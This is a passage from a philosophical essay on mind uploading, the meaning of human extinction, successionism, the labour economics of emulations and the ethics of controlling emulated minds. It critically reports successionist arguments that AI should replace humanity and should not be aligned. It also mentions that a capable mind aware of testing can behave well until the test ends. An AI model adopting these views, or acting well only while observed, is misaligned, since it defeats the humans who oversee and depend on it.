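Other groups are less confident. In a survey of cryonicists that McKenzie and colleagues cite, about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Philosophers have been asked whether a traveller survives a teletransporter that destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In the 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% leaned toward survival and 31% toward death. In a later one, 35% said survival and 40% said death. An upload is a bigger change than a duplicate made of flesh, so some of the philosophers who would step into the teletransporter might refuse the scan.

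The 2009 answers closely followed respondents' theories of personal identity. Among philosophers who held a psychological view, 67% thought the traveller would survive, compared with 12% of those who held a biological view. Uploading people would not settle the disagreement, because a faithful emulation would keep the original person's attitude to uploading. One practitioner remarked that an emulated sceptic would be upset to learn that it was an emulation.

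## Whether humanity continues if it becomes digital

Suppose that after Anna uploads, everyone else on Earth chooses to do the same within a century, and the last biological human dies peacefully. One upload says that humanity has just gone extinct, while another says that it continues in digital form. They may agree about every physical fact, and even about whether Anna survived her own procedure, but still disagree because they mean different things by "humanity".

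### Four meanings of "humanity"

"Humanity" can mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*, the people now alive, the line of descent from the first humans to future generations, or a set of values and ways of life, such as falling in love, telling jokes and burying the dead. So far nobody has had to choose among these meanings, because only members of the species have had human children or lived in human ways. Uploading and AI would make it possible for humanity to continue in some of these senses but not others.

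In one imagined future, everyone uploads by choice, as above. In a second, a company scans a hundred people and runs ten million copies of each, while everyone else dies unscanned and childless. In a third, a disaster kills everybody, leaving behind AIs that learned from human books, films and conversations. In a fourth, some people upload while others stay biological, and the two groups live side by side.

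| Case | The species | People now alive | Line of descent | Values and ways of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uploads by choice | Ends | Survive if uploading preserves a person | Continues if copying counts as descent | Continue at first, then may drift |
| A hundred people, ten million copies each | Ends | At most a hundred survive | Ends for nearly every family | A narrow sample continues |
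| AIs outlive an extinct species | Ends | All die | Continues only as a figure of speech | Some may continue, if AIs can have values |
| Biological and digital people coexist | Continues | Those who stay biological live on; uploads are in doubt | Continues | Continue, in two kinds of life |

Whether the species survives is the easiest question to judge. *Homo sapiens* ends in every case except coexistence, because a program has no cells and can't breed.

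How universal uploading would affect the people now alive depends on whether a person survives being uploaded. It might kill no one if the psychological view of identity is right, but it would kill everyone who goes through with it if the biological view is right. Creating a digital population of a billion by copying only a hundred people would be far worse on either view, because nearly everyone alive today would be dead.

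Whether uploads belong to the human line of descent depends on whether copying counts as descent. A child gets genes from two parents and grows into someone new, while an upload gets no genes and starts with one person's memories. If copying counts, uploads are in a way closer to us than our children are. But unless they find some way to have children, the line stops with the generation that uploaded, however long that generation lasts. AIs that learned from human culture are neither our offspring nor our copies, although Moravec called such machines "the children of our minds" (quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*).

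Continuity of values is the hardest to trace. New uploads would bring their old habits, but people who don't age or eat, and who can copy themselves, may not keep caring about the same things for long. If only a hundred people are uploaded, whoever selects them also decides which ways of life continue. Humans speak roughly 7,000 languages, and a hundred people could be native speakers of a few hundred at most.

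Émile Torres, a philosopher who defended transhumanists against Gubrud in 2010 and now attacks them, thinks some of them exploit this ambiguity. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. The first three cases in the table are terminal extinctions but not final ones. Someone who counts posthuman descendants as "humanity" can therefore campaign against human extinction while looking forward to the end of *Homo sapiens*, and the audience may not notice.

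The ambiguity is real, but Torres goes too far in treating it as a trick. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and doesn't mention our species. Anyone who reads it can see that a world of contented uploads might not count as a catastrophe. The definition becomes misleading when people shorten it to "human extinction" in speeches and headlines.

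### Whether humanity can move to another kind of body

Gubrud calls transhumanism "uploading writ large". He thinks transhumanists make the same mistake about the species that they make about each person. Believers in uploading say that a person has a pattern that can leave the brain, and transhumanists say that humanity has an essence that can pass from human beings into the products of technology. In his view, both claims rely on the idea of a soul but call it something else.

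The argument is weaker for humanity than for Anna. Gubrud's alternative to the soul was that each of us is one body leading one life, but humanity has never had one body. Everyone who was alive in 1850 is dead, and humanity is still here. It must therefore consist in something other than those particular bodies, and explaining that doesn't require a soul.

*The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) rejects an argument some people make that replacing humanity with AI would be just another change of generation. According to this argument, one generation gives way to another every thirty years or so and nobody objects, so if large language models and humans are fundamentally similar, replacing humanity with AI would be no different. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the ordinary turnover of generations shows that a group can outlast all its members, but not that every kind of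 newcomer would continue it. If the last residents of a village die and otters move into the houses, the village has not continued, even if the otters are very intelligent.

People who say that humanity could become digital need to explain what connects the digital beings to us. Gubrud thinks this connection is missing. At the end of his essay, he discusses "H+", the name that the transhumanist movement had adopted, and writes that whatever the "+" stands for, "I am sure it's not my kid." His objection is about descent, not souls. It is a strong reason not to count AIs that remain after humans go extinct as a continuation of humanity. It applies less clearly to uploads, since his child might choose to become one.

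### Improving people, replacing them and leaving them free to choose

Torres distinguishes technologies that improve the human condition from technologies that replace it with a posthuman one. Using artificial devices doesn't by itself make people posthuman. Torres points out that our ancestors used stone tools to scrape meat from bones, and that people today have pacemakers, cochlear implants and brain electrodes that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. All of these help human beings live as human beings. Uploads, by contrast, would have no physical bodies, would never age, and could share memories so easily that everyone would merge into a "giant amorphous digital hive mind." Torres concludes that we would classify them as a new species.

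Only some of these differences follow from being software. Uploads wouldn't age as bodies do, but they could have robot bodies, as Moravec's patient does. They also wouldn't have to merge, and Anna's upload might keep her diary as private as Anna did. The hive mind is a prediction about what uploads would choose, and if they chose to stay separate, they would be much more like us than Torres expects.

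Gradual uploading also makes the line between improvement and replacement hard to apply. Suppose a surgeon replaces 1% of a stroke patient's brain with a circuit that restores her speech. By Torres's standard, that is surely an improvement. After ninety-nine more strokes and ninety-nine more such operations, she has no living brain left, though no single operation seems worse than the others. The distinction is still real, just as day and night differ even though nobody can name the second at which dusk ends. But a government that wanted to permit improvement and forbid replacement would have to pick a percentage, and it would be hard to justify that limit to a patient whose next operation would exceed it.

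The line also depends on whether the patient survives uploading. If uploading preserves people, it helps a dying person about as much as anything could. Torres denies that it preserves them, because minds can be duplicated but selves can't. Readers who agree will think each upload replaces a person and universal uploading replaces everyone, while those who disagree may regard universal uploading as just a very large number of successful operations.

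Defenders of uploading can also appeal to what transhumanists call "morphological freedom", the freedom to change one's own body as one wishes. Adults already get tattoos, change sex and refuse blood transfusions, and uploading would take the same freedom further. The investor Peter Thiel expressed the general ambition in a New York Times interview that Torres quotes: "We want you to be able to change your heart and change your mind", and he went on to include the whole body. But he also said he would rather keep his own body than have "just a computer program that simulates me", so a person can want the freedom without wanting to be uploaded.

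The argument from freedom is a good defence of universal uploading by choice. A language can disappear because all the parents in a region decide, for their own reasons, to bring up their children in a more useful one. The loss is real, but it doesn't give anyone the right to make parents speak the old language. Likewise, if everyone really did choose to upload, stopping them would mean forcing people to stay biological and to have biological children. Someone could regret the end of *Homo sapiens* and still think that forcing people in this way would be worse.

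The argument does not justify a world in which a company copies a hundred people and lets the rest die out, or one in which AIs replace humanity after a disaster, because hardly anyone would have chosen either. It also shows only that uploading is permissible, which leaves open whether people would survive it or whether the result would be good. And it requires that people remain free to refuse, which economic pressure might prevent.

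Free choice would probably lead to coexistence, at least at first. According to Gubrud, David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, called Kurzweil's vision of a voluntary mass exit "sociologically implausible to say the least." Pearce's objection is reasonable, because it is hard to think of anything that all eight billion people have chosen to do, and an operation that removes the brain is unlikely to be an exception.

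### Artificial successors as insurance

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) consider an extinction that nobody chooses. They think human extinction would be terrible and want to prevent it. But if runaway climate change or an incurable virus were about to kill everyone, they would want artificial successors ready to carry on some of what was valuable about us.

Lavazza and Vilaça start from an argument by the philosopher Guy Kahane. If life on Earth is the only thing in the universe that is valuable in itself, then all value will disappear when that life does. Saving even part of it would then matter enormously. They also suggest that human knowledge and skills could be a gift to any aliens who eventually arrived.

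Each successor would be a humanoid robot that studied one person and learned to reproduce that person's voice, posture, tastes and affections. Lavazza and Vilaça take this idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot take the place of her sick daughter. They dismiss uploading in the usual sense, direct transfer from brain to machine, as "sci-fi". Engineers would load each robot with the person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. An algorithm would then select traits for all the successors to share, such as rationality and a dislike of harming others.

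These robots would be human-like AIs with human biographies. They would contain nothing from anyone's brain, and the algorithm would be designed to make them better behaved than the people they imitated. So the plan might preserve some human values and ways of life, but it wouldn't save the species or anyone now alive.

Lavazza and Vilaça also think the robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are. They accept that much of the value would therefore be lost, but give two reasons to think some would remain. The robots could behave morally even without moral feelings. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until sentient beings much like us existed again. The second reason is better because someone would eventually exist to benefit, but the robots would have to reproduce several billion years of evolution in much less time.

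Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that anyone could build billions of robots, so they also consider who should be copied. They ask whether only young people should have successors, whether criminals should be excluded, and how to keep the rich from taking all the places. They favour letting an algorithm decide, which they think would be less biased than the usual ways of making decisions. But someone has to decide what the algorithm should select for, and that choice would largely determine who is copied.

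The philosopher Alexandre Erler replied in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that the money and effort needed to build successors might do more good if people spent them on preventing extinction. He presses this objection hardest where AI itself is the threat, since a hostile superintelligence might well stop anyone from building successors. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might defeat it if enough of them were ready. Erler points out that such a network could presumably have saved the humans too.

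This argument holds for a hostile AI but not for every disaster. Lavazza and Vilaça note that even a superintelligence might not find a cure for every virus or reverse climate change in time. Erler grants that planning only for success could be irresponsible, so he considers what the insurance would provide.

Erler takes seriously the possibility that some of us could survive as unconscious machines. If memories, beliefs and desires can exist without experience, an unconscious robot might continue Anna's mental life, and on the psychological view she would have survived the extinction of humanity. But Erler doubts that she should be pleased. He asks who would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who became a superb pianist or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He thinks few people would, and his example is persuasive, because Anna might reasonably doubt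 that she would benefit from years she didn't experience.

Comparing the plan to insurance illustrates the same problem. When a house burns down, the insurer pays the owner, but if everyone dies and the successors feel nothing, nobody is left to benefit.

Erler describes a "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappears but the individuals who made it up live on as members of a posthuman species. Universal uploading would, at best, bring this about. Even if no human survived, he thinks the value of a world of conscious AIs with our better qualities would be much less doubtful than that of a world of unconscious ones. He therefore reads Lavazza and Vilaça's argument as a reason to study how to build conscious machines and how to test whether they are conscious.

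### Successionism

Lavazza and Vilaça want successors only if humans are doomed anyway, while successionists think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to succeed us even if we aren't doomed. In June 2025 the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium on this theme called "Worthy Successor" in San Francisco. About 100 guests came, according to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella told the reporter that the event was about "posthuman transition" and not about AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity." He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it rule the future instead of humanity.

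Faggella held another symposium that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports his argument there that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than the ability to have experiences and to matter morally. He compares this ability to a torch that humanity now carries, but says humanity might not be the best carrier. AI might take it much further and have blissful experiences and forms of value that we can't imagine. If so, he asks, shouldn't we let it?

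The argument fails if the AIs aren't conscious, because then no conscious beings would be left. Some sympathizers make this condition explicit. The astronomer Martin Rees appeared on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in an episode with a title to the effect that we should step aside if AIs are conscious.

Even if the AIs are conscious and could take what humans started further than humans can, it doesn't follow that humans should make way for them. People could create such AIs without ending humanity, so a successionist needs a reason why both can't continue.

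The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, argues that because resources are finite, what keeps a human alive might instead support artificial creatures with better lives. Once that is true, he thinks the kind thing to do is to have artificial children instead of natural ones and "engineer our extinction" so that the artificial creatures can have what we would have used. The argument works only if we should put resources wherever they produce the most wellbeing, no matter whose it is. Few people accept that in ordinary life. A couple who learned that another family would be happier in their house would not feel obliged to move out, let alone to die. And if artificial minds eventually had the resources of many planets, humans would need only a tiny share, so removing them would gain very little.

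An employee of a major AI company told Vox over cocktails after the New York event that the human spirit will in some sense live on even if no humans do, because humans wrote the text that trained the AIs. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." If a plague killed everyone, the libraries left behind would preserve the human spirit in much the same sense, but most of us would still want to avoid the plague. Unlike a library, an AI could use what it had read, but whether it carried on our values would depend on what it cared about rather than what it had read.

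It is hard to tell how many people hold such views. Vox says that successionism is no longer fringe and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal essay, calls it a niche position with influential believers. Not everyone who attended the symposium agreed with it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued there that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him, which suggests that Faggella doesn't think he has won over the public. Faggella's podcast series on worthy successors also includes dissenters. According to The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described in his episode a wiser civilization that uses AI as a tool, not as humanity's replacement.

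### What people said and what others say they said

Google co-founder Larry Page may be the most famous successionist, though nearly everything the public knows about his view comes from other people. In April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes Musk's account of Page's answer: "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives." Musk called this insane, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over other kinds of mind.

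Musk had told the story before, but *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* reports that this was his first time telling it under oath. The same article notes that Page hasn't commented and that the testimony served Musk's case. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports that Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. He told the jury that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult, so he had an incentive to make Page sound as alarming as possible.

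Page is also often quoted as saying that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The words come from *Life 3.0*, in which the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument he heard Page make. Torres presented them as Page's own in 2025, but wrote more carefully in 2026 that Page had "reportedly" argued this. Torres also cites a report that Page expected humans to merge with AI, after which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Expecting humans to merge with AI is different from not caring if they all die. Page may have held both views, changed his mind, or been misheard. The accounts agree, probably correctly, that he didn't want to hold digital minds back for the sake of humans.

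Torres's list of "pro-extinctionists" also includes people whose own words are more qualified than the label. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to create godlike beings who cared about each other and enjoyed themselves. This startling answer to a hypothetical question commits him to the view that humans could be worth giving up for good enough successors. But he was not proposing to give them up, and much of his public work aims to stop people from building superintelligent AI.

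When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, then said yes. Torres replies that Thiel wants to transform people so thoroughly that they would no longer be the same species, which is a fair reading of his hopes. But Thiel also wants to live on in his own body, so he does not want everyone now alive to be replaced. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who is also on the list, wrote in May 2026 that his company wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them", although his earlier remarks about merging with AI suggest otherwise.

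The computer scientist Richard Sutton fits the label better. According to Truthdig, he has said that "succession to AI is inevitable", that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. But even if he is right about what will or may happen, he needs a separate argument for not resisting it, since people try to delay death even though it has so far been inevitable.

### Preferring our own kind

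Page called Musk a speciesist in 2015, and Musk reportedly answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", as Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes him. The term comes from the debate about animals, where critics use it for people who discount an animal's pain merely because the animal isn't human. If that is a mistake, discounting a digital mind's pain merely because the mind runs on silicon looks like the same mistake.

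But Musk could accept all this and still be pro-human. The claim that we should hand over the world to an AI is much stronger than the claim that its suffering matters, which means that we shouldn't torture it. Parents usually care more about their own children than about other people's, and don't think they should swap their daughter for a more gifted girl. They can feel this way without believing that their children are objectively better or that other children don't matter.

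Vox makes a similar case against the cosmic point of view. Value is always value to someone, so it makes no sense to ask whether AIs are more valuable than humans without asking "to whom?", and "we're valuable to us." This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the universe has a preference. It doesn't show that an AI would be making a mistake by taking over, because AIs might be valuable to themselves in the same way. It also won't persuade a successionist who sincerely cares more about the AI future than about the human one. But it does show that the rest of us are entitled to object without first winning a debate about cosmic value.

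People who prefer their own kind still have to say which changes it can undergo and remain their kind. Pope Leo XIV, in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls on people to "remain profoundly human". Vox considers this too vague to guide anyone, because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws. If "our kind" means the species, then Musk's preference excludes uploads along with every other machine. If it means our descendants, or anyone who carries on our ways of life, it might include them. Someone can therefore be firmly pro-human and still not know whether to count Anna's upload as one of us.

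### Why a successionist and a would-be upload disagree

Anna and a successionist want different things from the same machines. Anna wants to upload so that a particular human being survives, while a successionist doesn't need any human to survive. Both can accept the end of *Homo sapiens*, which is why Torres puts them on the same list. Moravec held both views, and at the New York symposium people who hoped for mind uploading drank with people who were happy for humanity to end.

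Suppose a computer can run either Anna's upload or a newly designed mind that is cleverer, kinder and happier than she is. Anna wants it to run her upload. Shiller's argument favours the new mind, because it would make better use of the same electricity. His argument doesn't depend on whether the less efficient mind has a body, so if it is a good reason to replace biological humans, it will also be a good reason to replace uploads once something better exists. Likewise, if humans should hand over Faggella's torch because they aren't its best carriers, so should a digital copy with all of a human's limitations.

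Anna could try to keep up by upgrading herself. But a mind that could compete with the best available design might share very little with the woman who wanted to remember her grandmother's kitchen. On the psychological view, she might not survive the upgrades even if she had survived the upload.

They also disagree about how people should treat AI in the meantime. Vox reports that successionists think it wrong to hold AIs down or even to align them with human values. Anna has good reason to want them aligned, because she will depend on machines she may not control. If an AI that doesn't care much about humans takes charge of the data centre, it may use her server for something else.

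## What uploads would do to the humans who remain

Suppose uploading works for everyone who chooses it. Ben, who drafts contracts for a living, would rather stay as he is, and nobody tries to change his mind. He could still lose his job, and perhaps his savings, because uploads can copy themselves and, on fast enough hardware, think faster than he does.

### How one lawyer could take over a profession

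Hanson explained in 1994 how copying alone could put Ben out of work. His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist.

1. An investor offers to pay for a copy. It would have all of the lawyer's skills but none of her possessions, and it would have to find its own job. She agrees if she expects it to earn enough for a life worth living.
2. The investor lends the copy the price of its computer, and the copy repays the loan out of its wages.
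3. Contract lawyers still earn much more than a copy needs, so the investor pays for another copy, and then another. Ben took more than twenty years to raise and train, but a copy can start work at once.
4. Each copy pushes the wage down. Copying stops paying only when the wage is close to the lowest that any one capable upload will accept.
5. There are now more contract lawyers than ever, and a large share of them are copies of one woman. Ben, who needs food and a house, can't live on what they charge.

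A few willing uploads are enough to start this. An upload who refuses to copy herself doesn't slow it down much, and she loses her job along with Ben. Uploads can also take over trades in which none of them has trained, because one upload can learn the trade and thousands of her copies can share the cost of the training. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of running the computer, plus a copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two good candidates to compete. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he calls brain emulations "ems" and estimates that scans of 1,000 people, with 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, would bring almost all wages to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities.

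The change might not look threatening at first. In Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers initially do only the few jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise because people's remaining work becomes more valuable. Later the machines take over most jobs and wages can fall. Ben could therefore learn little about the next ten years from a few good ones. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

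### Living on capital

In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, biological humans can't earn wages, but they might live as pensioners do today. Their share of the world's wealth falls, but the amount they own rises fast because the economy may double every few weeks. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) thinks Hanson makes this sound darker than it is. The critic argues that robots would dominate humans only as ordinary workers "dominate" shareholders, and that being a shareholder is pleasant.

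If $1,000 in investments doubled every month along with the economy, it would grow to about $4 million in a year, but people with nothing invested would gain nothing from that growth. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, which uploads would make nearly worthless. Hanson therefore advises people to buy shares and property, and even to sell a fraction of their future wages in exchange for other assets. He expects that many won't, and that they will later ask politicians to fix the mistake.

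Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, doubts that even the investors would be safe. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, he argues that very clever uploads should be able to take the investment income too. Biological humans would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them.

Hanson replies that many groups could seize other people's property if they organised, but they rarely do. If short people killed all the tall people, for example, another group, such as blond people, might be attacked next, and some short people have close friends who are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wants uploads to live and work among biological humans and use the same banks.

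This is a reason to expect some restraint, but Ben would be easier to pick out than a tall person. Shareholders collect dividends because courts and police protect them, and in Hanson's world uploads would presumably staff both. Today's workers also expect to be pensioners one day, whereas no upload will become a biological human. Ben's best protection may be that Hanson's uploads retire too. After a few centuries of experience their minds become inflexible, and they then run at a slower speed and live on their savings. A working upload who wants to keep her own pension has a reason to oppose a law that lets people confiscate the wealth of slow minds.

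That protection would have to hold for a very long time by the uploads' clocks. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that if wars, revolutions and confiscations continued at their historical rate on digital timescales, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. Suppose a society of uploads confiscates property once a century by its own clocks. If its members think and act a thousand times faster than Ben, he would face ten confiscations a year. If they are only five times faster, he would face one every twenty years. How worried he should be therefore depends a lot on how fast uploads can run.

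### What it costs to run Anna

It also depends on price, which for now would be enormous. One 2026 estimate is that running a single emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. It would need that many mainly for their memory, because it has to keep 3 to 5 petabytes of synapse data available at all times, even for inactive synapses. With 20,000 chips at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, running Anna would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. To match a worker on a $40,000 salary, this would have to halve roughly 13 times.

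This comparison is a little unfair to Anna, since a human employee works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Hanson expects uploads to do most of their work through short-lived copies that start fresh in the morning and end when the day's work is done, so an employer could keep the chips running all the time. Uploads might also run somewhat faster than a brain.

| What the 20,000 chips produce | Cost of one human year of work | Halvings needed to reach $40,000 |
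|---|---|---|
| One person's normal output | $350 million | 13 |
| Work in all 8,760 hours of the year | $80 million | 11 |
| The same, at five times human speed | $16 million | About 9 |

If the cost halved every two years, uploads would take 18 to 26 years to become as cheap as that worker. It could happen sooner if simpler models of neurons were good enough. Hanson assumed in 1994 that a brain would need 10¹⁵ instructions a second, while the 2026 estimate is 300 to 1,000 times higher.

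Current connections between chips limit the model to about five times human speed. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and the chips have to exchange results before each new step. At a hundred times human speed, they would have one microsecond per step, which is about how long a message takes to make a round trip across the network. Hanson's typical upload thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so the world he describes needs hardware that is both cheaper and of a different kind.

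Ordinary AI may do the work for less. The 20,000 chips that run Anna could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so an employer would have to value her work more than all of theirs combined. Hanson avoided this problem by assuming that when uploads arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. That assumption looks much weaker now, because AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. If it is wrong, nobody will copy the contract lawyer a million times, because ordinary AI will draft contracts more cheaply. Ben will still lose his job, and so will the uploads, except perhaps where a client insists on a particular human being.

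Unlike Ben, Anna then has to pay to keep her mind running. She could save money by running more slowly. If her costs fell in proportion to her speed, as Hanson assumes, running at a thousandth of human speed would cost $350,000 a year, and she would experience less than nine hours in that year. She would also need cheaper storage than chip memory, because her synapses take up the same space however slowly she thinks. Anyone who uploads in order to live for a thousand years would need a way to cover these costs for all of that time.

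### Stolen computers and the case for hurrying

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) looked for what would make brain emulation catastrophic. One of the most important factors is whether people can keep control of their own computers. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal.

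Theft matters more with uploads than with ordinary software because a stolen computer comes with a workforce. An army that massacres a city's population destroys what the city produces, but Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker who replaces a digital population with copies of its own people, and leaves the hardware intact, gets the production as well. A thief who obtained one copy of Anna could run millions of her as slaves, which could be worse for her than death. Baum adds that if uploads crowd into a few giant cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could kill nearly all of them.

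Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that openness makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, and may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively lean toward openness. Their caution is wise, because skilled attackers still get into well-defended networks and nobody can recall published software.

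Their other main conclusion is that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner. While computers are still slow and expensive, the first uploads would be few and the change gradual, so Ben and his government would have time to adjust. Scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may also help, because more people would then be among the first uploads, though this conclusion is more tentative. Hanson similarly argues that a political delay would backfire. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first few uploads could multiply at once and leave no room for latecomers.

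The costs above support the first half of this argument. By one forecast, the world will have the equivalent of 40 million high-end chips at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 uploads if the chips did nothing else, so uploads that arrived now could not flood any labour market. But Schons's optimistic date for a complete human emulation is the late 2040s, and if the cost halved every two years, it would have halved about ten times by then. The first human upload might therefore cost little more than a human worker, which is the sudden change that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped to avoid.

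Baum would rather go slowly, and suggests there is a case for holding back neuroscience and brain imaging until people understand whether uploading is a good idea. But he acknowledges that the same research helps medicine, and he thinks its near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks. Hurrying would also be difficult, because nobody can speed up brain scanning by twenty years just by deciding to. Governments that tried would have less time to secure the computers, and the safety of the whole plan depends on that security.

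### Choosing the first person

If one person's copies might fill whole professions, it matters who that person is. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare choosing that person to deciding what sort of god people would like to have. They draw on how the first American astronauts and the donors to the Human Genome Project were selected. Their candidates would be volunteers from all over the world, aged 21 to 65, who are happy, compassionate and not much interested in power. Convictions for violent crime, brain injuries and certain psychiatric diagnoses, such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, would make people ineligible. The finalists would live with the researchers for as long as funding allowed, so that nobody could be selected on a good application alone.

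Researchers could in principle inspect every memory the volunteer has, including those that involve friends and relatives, so Feygin and colleagues want to consider asking the family for consent too. They would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers together, so that if one emulation behaved badly, the others could help contain it. They also want this done early, while scarce computing power still limits what the uploads can do.

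Choosing carefully whom to upload would help, but good character is only a partial safeguard. The tests would cover only some months of a person's behavior among other humans, so they couldn't show how she would behave after centuries or as one of a million copies.

Commercial selection could also undo the benefit of choosing a kind first volunteer. In Hanson's account, investors look for uploads who are capable, who value life even when it is hard, and who will work for very little. Copies that don't care about leisure or children displace those that do. Eventually most uploads hold the values of the few people who were most willing to live this way. Choosing the first volunteer well protects Ben only if somebody also controls who makes copies afterwards.

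### Whether protecting Ben would wrong Anna

Many of the obvious ways to control uploads are easy to justify if uploads are only software, but impermissible if they are people. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, develop this problem through a story set in 2080. A company called OpenMind builds Emma, an emulation that blends the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and tries to ensure she never harms humanity.

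Emma starts out incoherent, passes through something like dreaming or psychosis, and ends up with a mind as capable as a human adult's. The engineers put her in virtual worlds and let her believe she has escaped, to see what she would do if she were free. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They induce fear whenever she has a thought they don't want, until she stops having it. They make her averse to reflecting on her own values. Then they sell copies of her, some to armies and dictatorships.

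Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, deletes many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It also exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. The deception is especially hard to avoid, because a clever mind that knows it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. The company can learn how Emma would act in freedom only by making her believe she is free.

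Self-defence is a poor justification for OpenMind's deletions, because many of the deleted Emmas were too confused to threaten anybody and the company created whatever danger the later ones posed. Giving one copy pleasure doesn't make up for the suffering of another that no longer exists. Emma also can't give informed consent to a test that works only if she doesn't know about it, and the company has shaped the mind that would be consenting.

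OpenMind's best defence is that if it slows down, a less scrupulous rival will build something worse. Bradley and Saad reply that this reasoning helps create the race it describes, since every company can use it. They are right about companies as a group, but one company dropping out may not stop the race, and they concede that the ethics of such races are difficult. Doubt about whether Emma is conscious doesn't help OpenMind much either. In their view, even a 1% chance that she has interests like a human's would require a justification, given how many copies there are and how long they run.

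Emma's case is worse than Anna's would be. Anna chose to upload, began with a coherent mind and has values that no company installed. Nobody needs to torment her to shape her mind before releasing her. She is not obviously more dangerous than she was before uploading, except that she can now copy herself and, with enough hardware, think faster. So a government could regulate her copying and speed while leaving her thoughts alone.

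Her consent also has limits. If the contract lawyer agrees to be copied, the copy wakes up owing the price of its own computer. It remembers agreeing, but Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation would be bound by a contract it had no part in signing. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent can't reliably protect digital minds, because one unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass. Hanson predicts something very close to this. He stresses that his uploads would mostly be glad to exist, and they need not feel hunger or pain. But they would work about twelve hours a day for little more than the cost of running them, while people like Ben lived on the returns. If the uploads demanded a larger share, Baum would see it as the confiscation he fears, but they could fairly describe it as asking for higher pay.

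### What might protect both

According to *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), the vulnerability of emulated minds depends more on institutional design than on individual ethics. The same is true of Ben's. He can't protect himself by being nice to uploads, just as Anna can't protect herself by renting her server from someone kind.

**Property rights** require the least sacrifice from uploads, who need such rights themselves. But these rights help Ben only if he owns something, so governments would have to spread ownership before wages fell. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of natural resources and wealth, for example 10%, spread widely among people. Even a much smaller share could be enough, because 0.01% of an economy 10,000 times the size of today's would equal everything the world now produces. But people today often fail to protect weaker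 creatures even when it would be cheap.

**Taxes on uploads** could support people who own nothing. Hanson prefers them to a ban, because total wealth still grows and people who lose out can receive some of it. He notes that if every copy counts as a person, such a tax moves money from the poor to the relatively rich. A tax on the investors who profit from copying would avoid some of that unfairness. He advises against especially heavy taxes on uploads because they might give uploads a reason to revolt.

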